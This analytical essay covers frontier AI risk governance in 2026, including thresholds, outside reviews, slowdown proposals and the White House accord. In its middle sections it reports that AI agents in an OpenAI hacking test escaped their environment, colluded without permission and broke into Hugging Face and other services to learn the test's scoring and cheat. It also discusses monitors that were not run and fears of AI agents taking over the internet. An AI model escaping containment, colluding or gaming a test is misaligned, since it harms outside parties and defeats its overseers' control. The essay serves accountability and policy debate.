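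The example also shows why the authors would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. If 100 groups are trying instead of ten, the same doubling adds one percentage point, ten times the limit. Nobody knows how many groups are trying, or how well a laboratory test predicts success in making a weapon. Developers can measure a model's test performance much more reliably than they can estimate deaths. A numerical limit also gives them a reason to produce low estimates. The authors therefore think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and should have more influence as estimates improve.

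Someone would still have to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. These are value judgements, and Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the unsolved problems by three causes: scientists disagree on the answer, AI companies depart from established risk management, or companies don't do what everyone agrees they should. This matters for the argument about thresholds because better science would help only with the first. For example, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, though they could start now.

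In the usual order of risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk first and then assesses the risk against them. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026. In July it also decided that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if AI were the only thing keeping progress from slowing. In November it judged that it had met the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable because the concept is new, but the company was still adjusting the criterion while its models approached it.

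### Outside reviews and ratings

METR's reviews are the closest thing to an independent check on these judgements. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, in the February 2026 report, that the risk was very low. The review did not show that the risk was high. By August, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the public report understated the acceleration. METR could reach these conclusions only because Anthropic gave it confidential information. Anthropic had the right to redact that information from what METR published, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

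Outside groups grade the companies, mostly on what they publish. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated developers' risk management in 2025 and gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, followed by OpenAI at 33%. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, no company scored above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which might make it a hard grader, but SaferAI's scores are also low. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's rewrite. They also measure how well a company documents and organises its precautions, which is only indirect evidence of how dangerous its models are.

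### Whether the decision belongs to the companies

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that decisions about how much danger the public should bear belong to democratic deliberation, but that AI companies and some safety organisations have taken them over and used a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker limits. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI. They also accuse AI developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering without the strict methods behind them, making weak assurances sound strong.

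Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. British regulators later chose the same figure as their upper limit of tolerable risk to the public. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

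Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. The first adds everything up, so that disabling 365 people for a day each is as bad as disabling one person for a year. The second treats the single person's year as worse, because each further day harms that person more than the one before. He thought autocracies and armies lean towards the first and democracies use a mixture. An AI company that weighs a model's benefits to the world against its total risks uses something close to the first.

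The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted reactors and tested bombs, decided for itself how much protection was adequate. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore overstate the public's role when they write that broad democratic deliberation largely set American nuclear safety limits. Their main complaint doesn't depend on this history, because the AI companies that set their own limits profit from setting them loosely.

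The companies' defence is, in effect, that nobody else was ready to decide what risk was acceptable. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capability or by estimated risk. Governments at the summit said only that they intended to identify such thresholds. A developer with a finished model could not realistically wait for them to do that, and publishing its own rules was better than having none.

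AI companies also say they want governments to take over setting these limits. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require safety and security measures and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the danger depends on the choices made by those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and proposes principles for legislation.

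This was a good answer in 2023, when the alternative to a company's own rules was usually no rules at all. But it justifies only a temporary arrangement, and the companies have some influence over how long that arrangement lasts. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the industry lobbies the officials who would replace its limits with public ones, and that science advisers in the nuclear age had less freedom to lobby.

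A company that saw itself as standing in for a regulator could also involve the public more now. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its figures for nuclear risk in 1988, it invited people to dispute them. In its policy, Anthropic promises to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it doesn't state how high a risk would be too high, so an outsider who disagrees has no figure to contest.

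## The Hugging Face breach and the handling of AI-found security flaws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Nobody at OpenAI intended the breach, so whether Hugging Face's losses count as collateral damage depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen harm to an outsider.

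### Who set the conditions of the test

OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to protect the public, because it needs to know the most a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs. A model that refuses dangerous requests would score below its actual ability. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had therefore run the tests without the programs that normally block high-risk hacking.

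That is a good reason to switch off safeguards that get in the model's way, but not for going without monitoring, which can raise an alarm without changing the score. OpenAI already used software on many training runs to search models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on this test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring the company had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, but even a weaker monitor would have had some chance of raising the alarm.

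In its account, OpenAI names no person or committee that approved these conditions. Employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was less involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. The summary doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey approved this test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

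### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters saw messages containing the warnings, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously.

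The executives were trading safety for speed, as models of the AI race predict. But pressure to meet a release date can't fully explain what happened in July, because the AI model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

There were also warning signs in the tests themselves. In late May an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). In early July the models' activity caused an outage in part of OpenAI's research systems. Security staff fixed the faults they had found and let testing resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

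On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post about the incident. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". The blog post's wording is closer to an admission of fault, and the evidence supports it. By the time testing resumed, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its models might reach somebody else's systems, though it could not have known that Hugging Face would be the victim.

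OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, has since argued that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model told to hack a fictitious company had broken into a real one with the same name, and that Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies in three cases. Both labs blamed a contractor that had wrongly allowed internet access during the tests. These cases became public after the Hugging Face breach, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July, but they make another such accident at any of these companies much harder to excuse.

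OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alarms. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing in doubtful cases delays some of OpenAI's research but exposes outsiders to less of the risk.

### What Hugging Face lost

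Sabin reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login credentials and some internal data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets it hosts.

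Besides Hugging Face, the models broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reported that the models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

The test was valuable, and OpenAI could weigh that value against its risks, but the intrusion itself achieved nothing. The models broke into Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the break-in did not improve their results.

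Hugging Face was better placed than most victims would be. A hospital or a small charity might not have noticed the intrusion for months, but Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped it. The company announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23-page account that Hugging Face published two weeks later with the seven bullet points that were all OpenAI had offered by then.

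### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI investigated itself, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. It also invited two AI safety groups to study how the models had behaved: Redwood Research and METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts, far more than outsiders usually see.

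The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These numbers are well supported. But the researchers focused on the models' behaviour during a single week in July. They did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has an independent account of what the models did, but has to rely on OpenAI and the press for who approved the test and why staff let it continue.

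METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has some stake in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for such work, but the limits on its July inquiry are a good argument for the proposal.

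OpenAI later dismissed two of the employees who worked on the incident inquiry, along with a third member of its safety staff. One had been METR's technical contact. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak. They are not neutral about their own dismissal, and their letter doesn't establish that it was connected to the inquiry. The effect on other employees still matters, because the earliest known warnings about monitoring came from inside the company.

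### Disclosure, lawsuits and compensation

OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July, a day after tracing the activity to its own models. The law may not have required this disclosure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blames. OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability.

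OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May, but the attack became public only after the Hugging Face breach. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states told the company to preserve its documents. The states were using general investigative powers, which work only once officials have heard that something went wrong.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for full records of what the models had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, and Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for cooperating. He chose not to sue. The two companies do business with each other,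 which may have made a lawsuit less attractive.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law and a newer statute, AB 316, which prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

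AB 316 rules out one defence, but companies may still be able to plead ignorance. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because a hacker normally has to know what he is doing to break the law. OpenAI did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. If ignorance is a valid defence, companies that monitor their models less will be able to use it more easily.

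California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company's practices endanger the public and are therefore a "public nuisance" under state law, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. In a passage quoted in *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing its technology without the safeguards needed to "adequately protect the public". The Atomic Energy Commission had to apply a similar standard to reactors, but in California a judge may have to decide after the accident what protection was adequate.

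According to reports, neither lawsuit seeks money for Hugging Face. OpenAI did pause some training and put its largest planned run on hold because of the breach. Those delays give it a reason to take more care next time, but they don't repay Hugging Face for the cost of cleaning up.

### Flaws in other people's software

A model that can break into computers can also find security flaws so that software makers can fix them before attackers use them. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Developers call this approach staged access.

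The case for staged access is strong. If everyone gets a capable hacking model on the same day, attackers can use it at once, while defenders first have to find each flaw, write a repair and persuade people to install it. Staged access also benefits people outside the chosen organisations, because when one organisation repairs a program that millions of people use, everyone who installs the update is safer.

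But Anthropic decided who went first. Organisations it left out had to wait, even if they ran hospitals or water supplies, and their customers had no say. Anthropic could not consult everyone at risk without alerting attackers, but it could have asked a public body to help choose. A company that sells AI to large businesses has a commercial reason to favour them. It may also gain from exaggerating how dangerous its product is. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

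Organisations outside Glasswing had only about two months before the general public could use a model of the same class. Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and Anthropic has less control over those.

Finding flaws has turned out to be much faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone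 updates the ledger, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the flaws to be fixed.

The maintainers are third parties too. Many are volunteers who give their software away, and none of them chose to receive thousands of reports at once. If a maintainer has no time to act on a report, the flaw stays open while other people's models get better at finding it. Anthropic could reduce this danger by supplying a tested fix with each report or paying for the work.

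Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded across the industry in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, they would have exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025.

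### Weaknesses in encryption

Banks, phones and governments rely on a small number of encryption methods, so a weakness in one of them can expose far more people than a flaw in a single program. It also takes longer to repair, because every system that uses the method has to switch to another. Switching can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

AI found several such weaknesses in late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two in 1024-bit RSA, an old method of encrypting and signing data, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses and told the US government about them. Both say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

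In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), writing that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so it is unclear whether they had refused one.

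The NSA had a serious reason to ask. If an attack became public before banks and hospitals could change their systems, criminals could use it against people who had no way to defend themselves. The agency also has expertise that the companies may lack. But it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and an unrepaired weakness is useful for interception. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest.

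The NSA supplied some of the numbers behind an encryption standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had given itself a secret way to break the encryption. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Claude model traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator. A hidden weakness now looks much less likely, and the agency was probably innocent, but its silence let the suspicion last for a quarter of a century. If it now supervises AI research on encryption in private, outsiders will have similar reasons for doubt.

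The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing such findings carefully without slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Like the race argument, hers starts from what others will do anyway, but it has a better claim to protect third parties. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness, learning of it early gives defenders time to replace the encryption. Releasing a dangerous model early gives bystanders no such protection.

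Her argument depends on the repair arriving in time. Suppose a lab finds a weakness two years before anyone else would, and replacing the encryption takes three years. If the lab promptly tells those who must make the repair, people are exposed for one year instead of three. If it keeps the finding secret for those two years, nobody benefits from the discovery, and a thief might steal it. Research without a plan for repair could therefore leave the public worse off, and a pause would at least limit the number of unrepaired weaknesses that could be stolen. On the whole, Goldwasser has the stronger case, as long as the labs tell both the government and the people who can fix the problem.

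### Who was at risk and who had a say

| Decision | Who was at risk | Who had a say beforehand | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test conditions | Hugging Face, its users and other online services | OpenAI staff | Employees before the breach; outsiders only afterwards |
| First access to Claude Mythos Preview | Users of software that no chosen organisation was checking | Anthropic | Outsiders could complain but not overrule it |
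| Handling of the encryption findings | Anyone who relies on the affected methods, in any country | The labs and the US government | The labs could resist the NSA; outside experts could argue in public |

The need for secrecy explains some of these gaps. Anthropic could not publish a list of unrepaired flaws and ask users of the affected software for comments, and the labs can't describe a weakness in encryption to everyone who depends on it. That justifies withholding the details until a repair is ready, but not the rules for who is told first, how long a repair may take and who can appeal.

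OpenAI had much less need for secrecy about its test. It could not have asked Hugging Face for consent, because it didn't know which systems its models might reach. But it could have announced that it was running hacking tests without its usual monitoring, and let an outside body judge whether the isolation was good enough. Neither step would have required it to reveal any security flaws.

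## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government for help controlling how fast AI develops. Two months later, the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, but none of its commitments concerns the speed of AI development.

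### A letter and a resignation

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), began with 1,134 signatures, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). It later had 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

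ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request. The signatories want the option of slowing down and don't say when anyone should use it, which probably made it easier for senior people at competing companies to sign. Some would go further, including John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, who added that he wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

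Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

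Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", meaning AI far more capable than people.

### How 10% compares with the nuclear limits

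Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while nuclear regulators state their limits per year. If the annual risk p is constant, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives p ≈ 1.05%, or about 1 in 95 each year. This is roughly 100 times the British upper limit for a member of the public near a large plant, which is 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 1,000 times the British benchmark for new nuclear stations.

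The British limit applies to one plant, while Hubinger estimated the risk from AI as a whole. Dividing his figure equally among five developers would give each about 0.21% a year, still about 21 times the limit. The comparison also understates the difference, because a reactor accident would leave most people alive. Even for a disaster as large as a London flood, British regulators thought society might tolerate a yearly chance of at most 1 in 1,000.

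Even so, Hubinger's estimate is his own judgement about something that has never happened, and an equally well-informed colleague might say 1% or 50%. No one can check it by measurement, as a second engineer can check the failure rate of a reactor valve.

Waiting ten years won't settle the question either. Humanity would probably survive the decade whether the true risk is 10% or 0.1%, so survival would be only weak evidence that Hubinger was wrong. The risk also depends on what people do. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If warnings like Hubinger's made developers more careful, the risk might fall below his estimate.

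A regulator therefore shouldn't treat Hubinger's 10% as data. But his estimate would have to be about 100 times too high for the risk to meet the British limit. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator that its plant is safe enough, and if its own head of safety research put the risk that high and admitted to having no plan, the plant would almost certainly not get a licence.

### Amodei's plan

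A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the breach at Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

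Recursive self-improvement makes safety work harder because it leaves less time between models. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the one after it by a third. The next four intervals are 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. A two-month safety evaluation takes up a sixth of the first interval and more than 80% of the last. The company must then shorten the evaluation or wait for it while its rivals move ahead.

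Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He does not want to halt training, but he believes an extra year or two of such research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

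His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI. An evaluator already at OpenAI in May could have seen a model reach the internet without permission and asked why testing continued.

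Amodei also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, so the companies would need the government's help. He wants democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments too, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

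- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- they must test the models and submit to audits;
- they must admit embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law must provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

Assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly show outsiders what a company is doing. The speed limit and the pacing rules would restrict how fast it could develop AI. They would therefore do more to protect third parties from a race, and companies have more reason to resist them.

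Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI statute. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points but adds that liability is not enough on its own. It would not work, for example, after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

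### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

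A six-week delay at one company probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because its rivals keep training and its own researchers keep working. If each such delay gained three days, for example, it would take about 120 to gain a year.

The delay could do more if other companies copied it, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its rivals to race as well as to be more careful, even though, as Amodei accepts, a company can set an example without being in the lead. Rivals give up little by adopting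 an outside evaluator, but with a long delay they lose some of the lead they are competing for.

### What the companies signed

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

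The accord calls for four layers of controls but gives no dates. The companies set some dates in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What it should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
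| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These are useful precautions, and the rule against breaking into other systems directly addresses what happened at Hugging Face. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the same four layers and adds that the companies will meet regularly to share good practice. The December dates make the promises easier to check, although the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

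Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no new legal duties. If an external auditor finds that a company's controls are failing and the company continues training, the board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem. If the committee does nothing, the accord gives no official the power to stop the training or fine the company. Even an independent committee answers to a board that shareholders elect, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

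None of the four layers includes a risk threshold, so an auditor can report whether a company's controls work as intended but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the remaining risk is too high. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still release a model that its own safety staff thought had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Third parties have no role in the accord. Investors are better protected, because securities law requires companies to tell them about serious risks. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that warning can choose not to buy shares, but people without shares face the same danger and have no way to refuse it.

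The administration's AI task force, which agreed on the December dates with the companies, has a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The task force belongs to a government that wants America to lead in AI. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo supported blacklisting Anthropic, and his department buys frontier models.

The signatories said that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

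### The case against slowing down

On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

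Slowing down also has a downside, which Amodei feels personally. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Both the people who would die waiting for a cure and those who would die in an AI catastrophe are third parties to the decision about how fast to develop AI.

The disagreement depends on how likely people think AI is to cause extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a slowdown that postpones this by one year would result in six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives on average. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% would probably think a year of safety research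 could achieve that, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% would refuse the delay, because even removing all the risk would save fewer than six million lives on average.

This is a serious argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one for keeping the accord voluntary. The companies have already promised to hire auditors and set up board committees, so a law requiring them to do so would add little delay. It would also bind companies that did not sign. The administration could reply that laws are harder to correct when the technology changes, but a law could address this by leaving the technical details to a regulator who can update them.

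### Self-interest and captured evaluators

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but doesn't want him designing the rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current leader of the race. The company already follows many of the testing and auditing practices it wants the government to require of its rivals. Karpf adds that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

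Karpf mainly criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside some banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work would eventually apply for a job there. Matching Anthropic's salaries would require money from funders who are deeply invested in the company's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

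Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and has no power over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR has shown some independence by publicly criticising Anthropic's February risk report. But METR relies on confidential information from Anthropic, which could share less after a review it disliked.

Karpf is right about the incentives, and the accord's external auditors have the same weakness because each company hires its own. The government could fix much of this by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on AI companies, and barring them for some years from working for any company they have inspected. The law Amodei has called for on embedded evaluators would supply the legal force that Karpf says is missing, but it would not settle who employs the evaluators.

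The charge of self-interest is harder to assess. A rule that suits Anthropic may still protect the public, just as a carmaker with good brakes may sincerely support a braking standard. A better test is whether Amodei also backs rules that go against Anthropic's interests. He does so on liability, where his position would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits even when it had obeyed the law. His position is also close to that of Karpf, who wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

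### Whether the measures go far enough

Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei proposes but calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify taking part in the race. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence partly supports that criticism.

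Other critics want governments to act together. *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Such an agreement could bind companies and countries that would not slow down alone. But it would have to last long enough for alignment research to make progress, and some governments might cheat.

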